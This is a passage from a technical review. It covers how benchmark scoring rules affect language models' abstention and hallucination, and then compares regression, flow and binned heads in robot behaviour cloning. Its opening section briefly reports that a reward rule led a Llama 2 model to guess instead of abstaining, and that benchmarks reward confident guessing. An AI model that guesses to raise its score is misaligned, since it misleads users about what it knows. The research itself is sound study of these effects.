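o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, it scores far lower than the other model, and both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its high abstention rate was therefore largely a response to the instructions, and changing it required no new head, labels or training.

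They also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. Generating two answers and abstaining if they disagreed raised it further, to 0.30. Under ordinary accuracy scoring without a stated rule, the same method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

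These results show what the tests reward, but not that the tests caused the models to guess. In the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama 2, a reward rule did cause guessing, though in a small, older model. Developers also use other measures to choose between models, and it is hard for outsiders to estimate how much public benchmarks influence those choices.

### Errors on familiar questions

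Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that finetuning on unfamiliar facts makes language models give more false answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reported that this tendency grew with the proportion of new knowledge in the data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect. One explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not pretraining covered the subject.

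Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They finetuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 facts it already stated reliably and 8,000 it never got right. Then they tested it on other facts it had stated reliably before finetuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy ended at about 96%.

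Kaplan and colleagues next varied the names in the new facts. Invented names that resembled real ones caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while random strings of characters caused almost none, even with a million facts. The model should have developed a general habit of guessing in both cases, so they conclude that the main cause of the forgetting is interference between similar facts. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

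This doesn't refute the account of default answers, which concerns questions that were unfamiliar from the start. But it does limit what a cautious default can achieve. A question about Milan is familiar, so there's no reason to expect the model to fall back on "I don't know". The remedy that worked here was a different change to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

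The second term penalises the new model when its word probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy, which had learned the format of the questions but none of the new facts. This term reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, also preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instructions, the second term reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

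### When the cautious action is not the default, or not safe

A designed default also fails if the network treats an unfamiliar input as a familiar one. With a reward-predicting head, the clothing classifier that classified handwritten digits as ankle boots would have predicted a high reward for answering "boot". Adversarial images, which pushed predictions away from the best constant, could also turn an abstention into a confident answer.

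A model's answers to partly familiar questions are harder to predict than its answers to entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar ones. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* lists partly familiar questions as an open problem because the theory covers only entirely unfamiliar ones. A model may have enough information to give a person's profession but not their date of birth, and a single default for the whole answer would then be too cautious about the profession or not cautious enough about the date.

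Even when predictions become constant, the constant may not be the one the designer wanted. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that predict one column of a table from the others. It proves that the prediction is the same for every query so unusual that the attention layers weight all the training data almost equally. The network's weights and the average of the training data determine that prediction. The proof doesn't show that it equals the class shares or amounts to an abstention. Accuracy on these queries is the share of them that happen to belong to the predicted class.

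An explicit abstention as the default avoids the danger that Rocha and colleagues see in a plausible constant, because the user can tell that the model has not given an answer. But whether abstaining is safe depends on what happens next. In the image experiment, abstaining earned a reward of 0 on every picture, familiar or not, and no decision affected another. Kang and colleagues leave tasks with several steps to future work.

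No action a car can take has a fixed reward of 0. Stopping for an unfamiliar obstacle is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a railway crossing it could be the worst choice. If the training data contained only quiet streets, the network would have learned to predict a high reward for stopping, and reversion would push its prediction for stopping on the crossing toward that value.

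## Robot experiments that compare regression with generative heads

In behaviour cloning, a person operates a robot through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images and joint positions recorded at each moment. Most current systems predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out before the network predicts again from new observations. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. A regression policy has a point head and usually trains with squared error, while a generative policy has a head that outputs a distribution, such as a flow or diffusion head.

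Both kinds of low density affect these robots. Two people may do the same task differently, which leaves an output gap between their movements. A robot's small errors also add up until it reaches a position that no demonstration contains, where input data are sparse. On common benchmarks, the experiments suggest that the success of generative policies comes more from how they handle unfamiliar positions than from how they handle output gaps, which is the usual explanation.

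### The averaging argument

*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the common argument for generative heads. Human demonstrations often contain several valid actions for the same observation, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A head trained with squared error averages these actions, as with the steering angles around the fallen branch, whereas a flow head can produce any one of them.

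Zhan and colleagues measured how far the average action chunk lies from real ones in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. For each of 10,000 recorded moments, they found 30 similar moments in other demonstrations of the same task, sorted the action chunks that followed into two clusters, and measured the distance from the average chunk to the nearer cluster. In normalised units, this distance rose from 0.373 in the third of moments with the least multimodality to 0.546 in the third with the most.

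The method always produces two clusters, even where there is only one mode. If a single bell curve is cut in half at its mean, the averages of the two halves lie 0.8 standard deviations on either side. The mean then looks far from both cluster averages, although it is the most common value. The rank correlation between a moment's multimodality and its distance was also modest, at 0.29.

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) counted modes with a method that can return a count of one. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to the chunks that followed similar observations and counted the separate peaks (modes), ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, the method found 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9 modes. The table shows the average number of modes it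 found in robot data, for chunks of 30 movements.

| Dataset | Average number of modes |
|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping with two demonstrated methods | 2.27 |

The first five datasets come from simulation benchmarks, several of which earlier researchers had used to show that their policies could handle multimodal data. Datres and colleagues recorded the tissue-grasping data on a real surgical robot.

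An average close to 1 doesn't rule out a few important moments with more than one mode. If 3% of the moments in LIBERO had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.03, but a policy that failed at those moments might fail the whole task. The mode count therefore needs to be checked against how well regression policies perform.

### Matching the architectures

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared regression and flow policies on 28 common benchmarks. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured generative heads by giving them newer architectures. For the regression policy, they kept the flow policy's network, fixed its noise and time inputs at zero, and trained it with squared error to output the action directly.

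Regression and flow policies did about equally well on most benchmarks, whether the input was a list of object positions, images or three-dimensional points. Flow was ahead by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly ones that demand high precision. The largest gap was on Tool-Hang, where a simulated robot has to position and insert objects precisely.

Pan and colleagues also finetuned π0, a large pretrained robot model that normally uses a flow head, on LIBERO's 130 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent on four groups of tasks.

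| Head and loss | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point head, squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Point head, absolute error | 95.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 62.4 |
| Flow head | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |

On the long tasks, replacing squared error with absolute error lowered the point head's score by about 16 points, more than four times the gap between the squared-error point head and the flow head. Anyone who tested the point head only with absolute error would have greatly overestimated the benefit of flow.

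On Tool-Hang, architecture mattered as much as the choice of head. The best success rates with three architectures were 31%, 50% and 73% for regression and 73%, 89% and 87%, respectively, for flow. Flow did better with every architecture, but flow with the weakest architecture only matched regression with the strongest.

### Three tests of the averaging explanation

Flow's remaining advantage on precise tasks could still come from not averaging different actions. Pan and colleagues first looked for separate modes in the actions of trained flow policies at moments where several actions seemed equally good. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and from a point on the block's axis of symmetry it can go around either side. In Kitchen, the robot can start with any of several jobs. In Tool-Hang, human demonstrators paused for different lengths of time just before making contact.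 At each of these moments, the sampled actions formed a single cluster.

The researchers then drew 64 actions at each moment and had the robot carry out their average. If the samples had included paths around both sides of an obstacle, averaging them should have caused the failure expected of a point head. The success rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen.

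Both results show that the trained policies rarely used more than one mode, but the demonstrations may still have contained more. A flow head might learn only one of two demonstrated routes. Its samples would then form one cluster and their average would work well, even though the head had not averaged the two routes as a point head would.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion policies drop modes in this way. They balanced the Push-T data so that every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes, then trained ten policies from different random seeds. On average, a policy pushed in the same direction in 97.6% of trials, and that direction varied with the seed. The policies still covered about 95% of the target.

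Pan and colleagues' remaining test is stronger because it changes the demonstrations. They had a trained flow policy perform the task with its noise fixed at zero, then used its movements as the new training data. This policy always does the same thing in the same situation, so a regression head has no differing actions to average.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
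| Deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 8 points remained. But it shrank by more than half, so variation among the human demonstrations may account for much of the original gap. The new demonstrations may also have been easier for a network to learn, because another network produced them.

#### Why conflicting actions are rare

Pan and colleagues think that few modes appear because the demonstrations are sparse. An observation contains many numbers. Even 20 numbers with two possible values each would give about a million combinations, and a few hundred demonstrations would visit most of them once or never. Two people may pass an obstacle on different sides, but the recordings seldom show them doing so from exactly the same position.

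When two demonstrations take different sides, a point head can fit both by switching sides abruptly between one recorded position and the next. In Kitchen, where demonstrators did the jobs in different orders, regression and flow policies completed the jobs in about the same number of different orders over 1,000 trials. A regression policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so its variety came from small differences in the robot's situation.

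One might expect a flow head to switch more sharply, since it computes its answer in several steps. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this for distributions with a single peak of a certain regular shape, which includes the bell curve. If the ideal velocity changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the observation, and $1/\kappa$ is the variance of the bell curve, the finished action changes by at most

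$$L\sqrt{1+\frac1\kappa}$$

per unit. For a variance of 0.01, the square root is 1.005, so following the whole path adds almost nothing to the sharpness of the velocity itself. In their measurements, the regression policies were the more sensitive ones. A small change in the observation changed the action by 0.90 per unit for regression and 0.45 for flow on Push-T, and by 1.71 and 1.41 on Tool-Hang.

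A much larger dataset would contain more pairs of nearly identical observations followed by different actions. To fit them, a point head would have to switch between actions more and more abruptly, and it would eventually average them. The parity on these benchmarks may therefore not extend to robots trained on very large collections of demonstrations. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears when one policy learns many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave the same question open for large datasets from real robots.

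### A regression policy with two steps

To find out what else could give flow its advantage, Pan and colleagues divided flow training into three components: learning a distribution, adding noise during training, and computing the answer in several steps, each with its own training target. They then built a minimal iterative policy (MIP), which keeps the noise and the steps but isn't trained to learn a distribution.

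MIP uses one network $\pi$ with three inputs: the observation $o$, a rough version of the action, and a number that identifies the step. With $a$ as the demonstrated action and $z$ as random noise, its loss is

$$\big\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\big\|^2+\big\|\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\big\|^2$$

The left-hand term trains an ordinary regression policy. The right-hand term trains the same network to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy of it. When the robot runs, there is no noise. The network makes a guess, $\hat a_0=\pi(o,0,0)$, and then refines it:

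$$\hat a=\pi(o,\;0.9\,\hat a_0,\;0.9)$$

The noise forces the network to use the observation in the refinement step. If the training input were always exactly $0.9a$, the network could reach zero loss by dividing by 0.9, and would later return its own guess unchanged. With noise, dividing by 0.9 leaves a typical error of 0.11. Pan and colleagues add that the noise prepares the network for its own imperfect guesses by training it on inputs near the correct action but not exactly on it.

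MIP succeeded about as often as flow, although it runs the network twice per action chunk instead of nine times. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, its success rate averaged 92.7%, compared with 92.5% for flow and 90.6% for regression with squared error. On Tool-Hang, MIP's best success rates with the three architectures were 80%, 92% and 82%.

Pan and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. The table shows average success rates on Tool-Hang.

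| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MIP | 0.80 |
| Noise in both steps | 0.80 |
| Refinement trained on the network's own guess plus noise | 0.64 |
| Two steps without noise | 0.54 |
| One step with noise | 0.54 |
| Two steps with noise, but no target for the guess | 0.42 |

With only the noise or only the extra steps, the policy did far worse than MIP. Adding noise to the observations as well as the actions lowered performance further. The best success rate on Tool-Hang was 13% with one architecture and zero with the other two, probably because the noise made different situations look alike. The benefit therefore doesn't come from noise as a general way of varying the training data.

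These results are good evidence that a policy can match flow on the benchmarks without learning the distribution of actions. They are weaker evidence that averaging plays no part, because the refinement step can undo some of it. Suppose 51% of drivers pass the fallen branch from the steering example on the right, at +1, and 49% on the left, at −1. The ideal guess is the mean, 0.02, which hits the branch. The refinement step then receives 0.018 and has to estimate which answer the noise came from. Its ideal output is

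$$\tanh\!\Big(90\times0.018+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.51}{0.49}\Big)\approx0.93$$

which passes safely. At an exactly even split, the output stays at 0 and the car crashes. A real network might not behave this way, because inputs so close to zero almost never occur in training. But the calculation shows that two steps of squared error can pull an average back toward one of the demonstrated answers.

### Actions in unfamiliar positions

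Regression, flow and MIP had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, even on tasks where their success rates differed. Those demonstrations contain only positions that a competent person reached. A few small errors can take a robot outside those positions, so Pan and colleagues also tested the policies in positions reached by disturbing a demonstrated movement.

No demonstrator acted from exactly those positions, so there is no correct action to compare with. Pan and colleagues instead took the demonstrated actions at neighbouring positions and asked how much of a predicted action lies outside the space that those actions span. If $P$ projects an action onto that space, the off-manifold error is

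$$\|\hat a-P\hat a\|$$

Suppose all the neighbouring demonstrations move the gripper horizontally, in various directions. A prediction that moves it 0.6 forward, 0.3 sideways and 0.2 down has an off-manifold error of 0.2, because only the downward part counts. The error measures whether an action is plausible, not whether it is correct, so moving 0.6 backward instead of forward would give the same error.

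On Tool-Hang, flow and MIP had lower off-manifold errors than the other methods. The version with two steps but no noise had an error of 0.057, about the same as ordinary regression's 0.058. Pan and colleagues conclude that refining an action in steps keeps it close to what an expert might do, as long as training includes noise. They measured only 32 positions on one task, though with three architectures.

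The average of several demonstrated actions always lies in the space they span, so a policy that perfectly averages a left and a right grasp has an off-manifold error of zero. A difference in this error between regression and generative policies therefore reflects some fault of the regression policy other than averaging between modes.

Pan and colleagues offer a conjecture about why off-manifold error matters most in precise tasks. When a robot inserts a part into a hole, a small error in one direction can jam it, while a larger error in another direction may be harmless. If low off-manifold error means smaller errors in the directions that matter, it could raise the success rate without lowering the average error.

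They also say that no known mechanism explains why flow and MIP produce more plausible actions. If the demonstrated actions lie on a simple surface, a regression network should learn to stay on it too. Repeated steps offer more chances to return to the surface but also more chances to leave it. Their mathematical analysis of simple linear models did not reproduce the effect.

### Tasks with several real answers

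Where the demonstrations do conflict, point heads fail as expected from the averaging argument. Datres and colleagues' regression policy never succeeded on any of their four artificial navigation tasks, because it followed the average of the routes into invalid territory. It also scored 0% on the real tissue-grasping task. Success there didn't require both grasping methods, though, since one generative policy had collapsed to a single method during training and still succeeded 85% of the time.

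A policy that keeps many modes can still produce invalid paths between them. On the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, the generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of trials. Datres and colleagues examined a flow policy's output for noise values that lie between those leading to different routes. On these two tasks, about half of the intermediate values produced invalid paths between routes. On the two easier tasks, the policy switched much more sharply between routes, almost none of the intermediate values produced invalid paths, and success was 99% or higher.

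#### Restoring lost modes

Zhang and colleagues asked why diffusion policies drop modes that are equally common in the data. They calculated the ideal output of a diffusion head directly from the Push-T demonstrations and sampled from it with the usual number of steps. The samples went in both directions about equally often, so this type of head can produce both. Starting from 256 noise values, the ideal head reproduced 174 different action chunks from the demonstrations, while the trained networks reproduced 2.6 on average.

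They attribute the collapse to the random pairing of actions with noise. A clockwise and an anticlockwise push often look alike once training adds noise, so the network learns an average response and separates the two too weakly later on. Their remedy, immiscible diffusion, pairs the actions in each training batch with noise so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. If a batch contains the actions −1 and +1 and the noise values 0.5 and −0.8, it pairs −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.5. The starting noise then carries information about the mode. The method doesn't change the architecture or how the robot runs the policy.

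The table shows how often each policy used the mode least used under ordinary training, and the policy's success rate. For Push-T, the last two columns show the share of the target covered.

| Task | Least-used mode, ordinary | Least-used mode, new pairing | Success, ordinary | Success, new pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
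| Place Bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe (four modes) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code (four modes) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit to plate, real robot | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin, real robot | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Restoring the modes hardly changed success on the simulated tasks with two modes, but success was lower on both simulated tasks with four modes and on both real-robot tasks. The real-robot comparisons used one trained policy of each kind, and the differences were only three and two successes in 20 attempts. In Rotate QR Code, the restored mode worked in only 40% of the trials that used it, so part of the drop in success came from using a movement that the policy had not yet learned well.

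In all seven tasks, every demonstrated mode would have worked, so a policy that learned only one was at no disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues argue that an alternative becomes valuable when something, such as a new obstacle, blocks the preferred movement. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. A policy would also have to select the alternative when the preferred movement was blocked, and one that chose at random with equal probability would often select the blocked movement.

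#### Adding randomness only where it is needed

Jia and colleagues try to get the benefit of several modes without paying for it throughout a task. Their MARS policy changes the starting point of a flow head. For each part of the action, a small network outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the flow starts from

$$(1-w)\times\text{recent movements}+w\times\text{noise}$$

At $w=0$, the policy continues from what the robot has just done and always gives the same action in the same situation. At $w=1$, it is an ordinary flow head. To learn the weight $w$ without labels, the program finds moments in the data with similar recent movements and measures how much the next actions differ. An extra term in the loss raises $w$ if the starting points vary less than those actions do, while the rest of the loss tends to lower it. The weight also sets the number of steps. If the maximum is ten and the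 largest weight is 0.3, the policy takes three steps.

On four simulated tasks with several valid strategies, MARS learned faster than ordinary flow and kept a similar balance between the strategies. A deterministic policy that always started from recent movements sometimes learned fastest but often failed completely on the same task. On four real tasks, MARS raised the average success rate by 16.67% over flow and cut the time per prediction from about 28 milliseconds to 5. Jia and colleagues deliberately recorded balanced demonstrations of two strategies for each real task, so these tasks contain far more ambiguity than the common benchmarks. On at least two of the real tasks, each policy made only ten attempts.

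An extra loss can narrow a flow head's choices even though the head's form stays the same. In one simulation, an ordinary flow policy went through four gaps between obstacles 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 trials. Adding a penalty on the absolute error of the finished action changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4. MARS therefore reduces this penalty wherever it detects several valid actions.

On two tasks with only one strategy, stacking and picking up cubes, MARS also learned faster than the deterministic policy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the noise absorbs small differences between demonstrations and makes training smoother. This differs from Pan and colleagues' explanation, refinement in steps, but in both cases noise during training helped even when there was only one strategy to learn.

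## Robot experiments that compare discrete with continuous heads

Most recent robot policies output movements as real numbers, through regression or a flow head. Designers moved away from binned heads partly because they expected rounding to make robots imprecise. In October 2026, Yi and colleagues tested that expectation by swapping the heads of a large policy. Rounding mattered little in their experiments, and factorization error hurt the binned heads more. This error occurs when a network picks each part of a movement independently and the parts don't fit together.

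### Four heads on one backbone

The experiment compares four heads, which differ in whether they output real numbers or pick a bin for each number, and in whether they produce their output in one pass or over several steps. The two one-pass heads are continuous regression, a point head trained with squared error, and binned regression, which uses a separate softmax for each number. The other two take several steps. Continuous flow turns noise into real numbers, and binned flow starts from random bins and revises them.

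All four heads use the same backbone design, PaliGemma, a pretrained network with about three billion weights that reads images and text. Each head adds about 370 million weights and predicts 24 successive targets for the robot's hand. Each target has seven numbers for position, rotation and grip, so a binned head has to select a bin 168 times per action chunk.

The binned heads divide each number's range into 512 equal bins and return the centre of the chosen bin. If the range is −200 to 200 mm, each bin is 0.78 mm wide, so rounding changes a number in that range by at most 0.39 mm. On new demonstrations from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks in kitchens, the heads' average errors were between 12 and 20 mm, so rounding would add little. Small errors could still build up over a long task, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that their effect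 grows only polynomially with the task's length if the robot's dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth enough.

The table shows success rates on RoboCasa, in percent. Each evaluation covered 500 attempts, and Yi and colleagues averaged five of them.

| Head | Without guidance | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous regression | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Continuous flow | 50.8–51.9 | 52.7 |
| Binned regression | 27.1 | 49.2 |
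| Binned flow | 52.3 | 53.9 |

The difference between the two flow heads is smaller than the variation between evaluations. Yi and colleagues picked the best of five saved versions of each policy. They could also choose the guidance strength for every head except continuous regression, which therefore had fewer chances at a high score.

### How guidance works

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the influence of what the robot observes. In a tenth of the training examples, the program replaces the encoded observation with a learned placeholder, so the head also learns which actions are common overall. To make a prediction, the head runs once with the observation $o$ and once with the placeholder $\varnothing$, and the program combines the two probabilities of each bin $k$:

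$$p_{\text{guided}}(k)\;\propto\;p(k\mid o)\left(\frac{p(k\mid o)}{p(k\mid\varnothing)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that, given the observation, standing still has a probability of 0.10 and one movement has 0.08, while their overall probabilities are 0.20 and 0.01. Without guidance, the robot stands still. With $\lambda=2$, the movement becomes about 200 times as likely as standing still, because the observation makes the movement eight times as likely as it is overall and standing still only half as likely.

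For continuous flow, the program combines the two velocities in a similar way. *ACG* (2025) describes how robot policies often apply guidance only to the instruction and leave the camera images in place. Yi and colleagues use a placeholder that also removes the images and the robot's own position.

### Does binned regression beat continuous regression?

Yi and colleagues conclude that binned regression consistently beats continuous regression. But on RoboCasa with equal-width bins, this is true only with guidance. Without guidance, binned regression is almost 12 points behind.

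Yi and colleagues didn't apply guidance to continuous regression. They argue that it can't help a head that outputs a single answer, because the same formula would only push that answer away from the average training action. For example, with $\lambda=2$, a prediction of 10 mm and an overall average of 2 mm would give $3\times10-2\times2=26$ mm. That is a good reason to leave guidance out, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of bins and guidance, so it can't show that bins alone are better.

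The appendices repeat the comparison with other settings. With a newer pretrained backbone, binned regression scored 55.8% and continuous regression 42.4%, though again only the binned head used guidance. With the original backbone frozen, both regression heads scored 10.2%, and both flow heads scored below 14%. Adapting the backbone therefore made more difference than the choice of head.

Yi and colleagues also trained smaller policies from scratch on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks, but this comparison is less controlled. Each evaluation had only 32 attempts, and they report each head's best score over several settings, which for binned heads included two kinds of bin. The networks also differed in more than the head, since the binned ones represented a chunk for a one-armed robot as 100 separate elements and the continuous ones as 10.

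The best evidence for binned regression without guidance is a RoboCasa run in which it scored 49.8%. The run used equal-frequency bins, which are narrow where training values are common and wide where they are rare. It also used a different training recipe, and Yi and colleagues chose how often the robot replanned by looking at the scores, so the bins may not fully explain the result.

Bins also made the policies less sensitive to how the data represent a movement. When the targets were absolute positions in the workspace instead of distances from the hand's current position, continuous regression fell from 38.8% to 17.4%, but binned regression only from 49.2% to 46.8%. Absolute positions contain a large offset that has little to do with the movement. Similarly, Imani and colleagues found that adding a constant to sine curves slowed training with squared error but not with bins.

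### Smoothed movements and mixed plans

Continuous and binned regression tend to make opposite errors. Squared error averages over the possible timings of a movement, which smooths it. To measure this, Yi and colleagues use jerk, which they calculate from four successive positions:

$$a_{h+3}-3a_{h+2}+3a_{h+1}-a_h$$

A hand that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a jerk of 0, while one that waits, jumps and waits again, through 0, 0, 1 and 1, has a jerk of size 2. The jerk ratio is the average size of the jerk in the predicted chunk divided by that in the demonstrated chunk, so a ratio below 1 means the prediction is too smooth.

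Across eight data sources, the median ratio was between 0.04 and 0.29 for continuous regression and between 0.29 and 1.31 for binned regression. Both flow heads were in between, at 0.23 to 0.55 for continuous flow and 0.34 to 0.59 for binned flow. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean the movement is right, because false changes of direction also add jerk, and rounding can too. Independent rounding errors in four successive positions typically produce a jerk of about 1.3 bin widths.

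Yi and colleagues then fitted simple curves with known answers. On a broad wave with small, smooth ripples, the squared error of continuous regression was about 250 times lower than that of binned regression. When small square steps replaced the ripples, binned regression's error was 3.2 times lower. A network trained with squared error on rounded values behaved like continuous regression on both curves, so rounding itself doesn't explain the advantage on steps. A more likely cause is that the program picks the highest-scoring bin. The scores can change gradually while the chosen bin jumps, so a smooth network can produce a sharp edge.

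The grip command should also jump between values, because demonstrators only open or close the gripper. For the binned heads, 22% of grip commands were more than about one bin away from any demonstrated value, compared with 78% to 94% for the continuous heads. Many of these misses may be harmless, since a command slightly short of "closed" can still close the gripper.

Because binned regression can jump between values, it can also switch plans partway through a chunk. In one RoboCasa task, closing a fridge, the robot could keep moving throughout the chunk or move and then hold still. A head that chooses each position separately can alternate between the two plans.

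### Reducing the mixing

Yi and colleagues estimated the mixing by counting ambiguous position values, meaning those whose predicted distribution had two peaks at least eight bins apart, each with at least 10% of the probability. Of the 72 position values in a chunk, an average of 3.01 were ambiguous for binned regression and 0.57 for binned flow with ten steps, a 5.28-fold reduction.

Binned flow can fit later choices to earlier ones, but with few steps it has to update many related values at once, as *Infinite Mask Diffusion for Few-Step Distillation* (2026) points out. Binned flow averaged 4.94 ambiguous values per chunk with two steps and 0.22 with twenty.

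However, the number of ambiguous values doesn't track success closely. Two-step binned flow had more of them than binned regression but succeeded 47.0% of the time without guidance, against 27.1% for binned regression. Going from five steps to twenty cut the count by a factor of seven without consistently improving success. The count measures ambiguity in individual values, not how often a finished movement combines two plans. Factorization error is a plausible cause of binned regression's low score, but the count alone doesn't show how much of the gap this error explains.

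Yi and colleagues attribute the benefit of guidance to sharpening, which leaves fewer competing answers. Guidance did make the predicted distributions much narrower. But binned regression always takes the most likely bin, and sharpening a distribution doesn't change which bin that is. Guidance can improve this head's predictions only by making a different bin the most likely.

Guidance may work by correcting a bias toward common actions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the demonstrator stands still, which always falls in the same bin, and a 70% chance that the hand moves by an amount spread evenly over 20 bins. Each of those 20 bins has a probability of only 3.5%, so a robot that picks the most probable bin stands still, even though movement is more likely. Guidance counteracts this by favouring bins that are rare overall. Bins of equal frequency would also reduce the bias, which fits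 the finding that guidance made almost no difference with them (49.8% without and 49.0% with). Yi and colleagues have no firm explanation for that finding, and the one suggested here is untested.

Choosing the time steps in sequence is another way to keep a plan consistent. Yi and colleagues trained a binned head that predicts each of the 24 steps from the observation and all earlier steps. Without guidance, it succeeded 42.8% of the time, well above binned regression but below binned flow. It still chose the seven numbers within each step independently, so it could mix plans within a step. With guidance, it reached 48.3%, slightly below guided binned regression, which needs only two passes through the head.

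Too much guidance can hurt performance. At $\lambda=4$, success fell to 43.1% for continuous flow and 49.8% for binned flow. With only two steps, continuous flow succeeded 45.6% of the time without guidance but 0.3% of the time at $\lambda=2$. *Habilis-$\beta$* (2026) reports that strong guidance can make a robot's motion overly aggressive, and limits this by scaling the guided velocity back to its unguided length. *MOSS* (2026) used stronger guidance to try to make a real robot use a requested movement that it had been neglecting. On a task with cups, the robot used the movement more often and its success rose from 55% to 70%. On two other tasks, it used the movement only somewhat more often, and success fell by 15 and 10 points.

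### Prediction error and neighbouring bins

A head's prediction error, measured as its distance from the demonstrated positions, was a poor guide to its success rate. On all four RoboCasa datasets that Yi and colleagues checked, continuous flow had a larger error than continuous regression, although its success rate was about 14 points higher. Guidance raised the average error of the head that predicts one step after another from 18.4 mm to 24.4 mm, but it also raised that head's success rate.

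This may be partly because such measures can give a better score to an average of the correct answers than to any one of them, as squared error did in the steering example.

Yi and colleagues tested whether the binned heads had learned which bins are neighbours by comparing the weight vectors that produce each bin's score, using policies trained on data from a real two-armed robot. The vector most similar to a bin's own belonged to a direct neighbour for 88% of bins in binned regression and for all bins in binned flow. Similarity fell with distance and reached chance level at about 45 bins apart.

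This analysis covers only the 222 bins that occurred at least 50 times in the validation data. The other 290 never occurred there, so it's unclear whether the heads learned where those bins belong in the range.

Training the models with information about the order of the bins helped little. Giving some of the target probability to nearby bins raised binned regression's success rate by 2.1 percentage points, and its RoboCasa scores already include this smoothing. For binned flow, Yi and colleagues tried training noise that moves values to nearby bins more often than to distant ones. The better of two versions scored 52.8%, about a point below ordinary binned flow, and the other scored 4.6%.

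### Responding to a changed observation

A policy should react when the scene changes, but a tiny disturbance shouldn't change its plan much. To measure reactions, Yi and colleagues took pairs of moments four steps apart in new demonstrations and divided the change in each head's average prediction by the change in the demonstrated movement. To measure stability, they slightly disturbed a simulated robot and calculated how far the predictions shifted beyond the variation between two samples from the same observation.

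| Head | Reaction relative to the demonstrator | Shift after a disturbance | Shift as a share of normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous regression | 0.58 | 0.15 | undefined |
| Continuous flow | 0.63 | 0.04 | 6% |
| Binned regression | 0.94 | 0.30 | 213% |
| Binned flow | 0.70 | 0.23 | 19% |

Binned flow reacted more than continuous flow. Yi and colleagues also call binned flow stable, but this depends on the measure. Its shift was nearly as large as binned regression's, and looks small in the last column only because its samples vary so much. The measure compares only the size of the changes, so a large reaction can also be wrong.

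Continuous flow stayed closer to the training data than binned flow did. Both heads' predictions were nearer to similar training movements than real new demonstrations were, by about 10% of the typical distance for continuous flow and 1.5% for binned flow. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that flow heads produce plausible actions after a disturbance. Yi and colleagues suggest that staying so close to the data can make a policy react too slowly.

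None of these tests took the robot far from its training data. The disturbances changed its measured position by at most about 0.02 in normalised units, while neighbouring training positions were typically 0.32 apart.

### Tokens for whole movements

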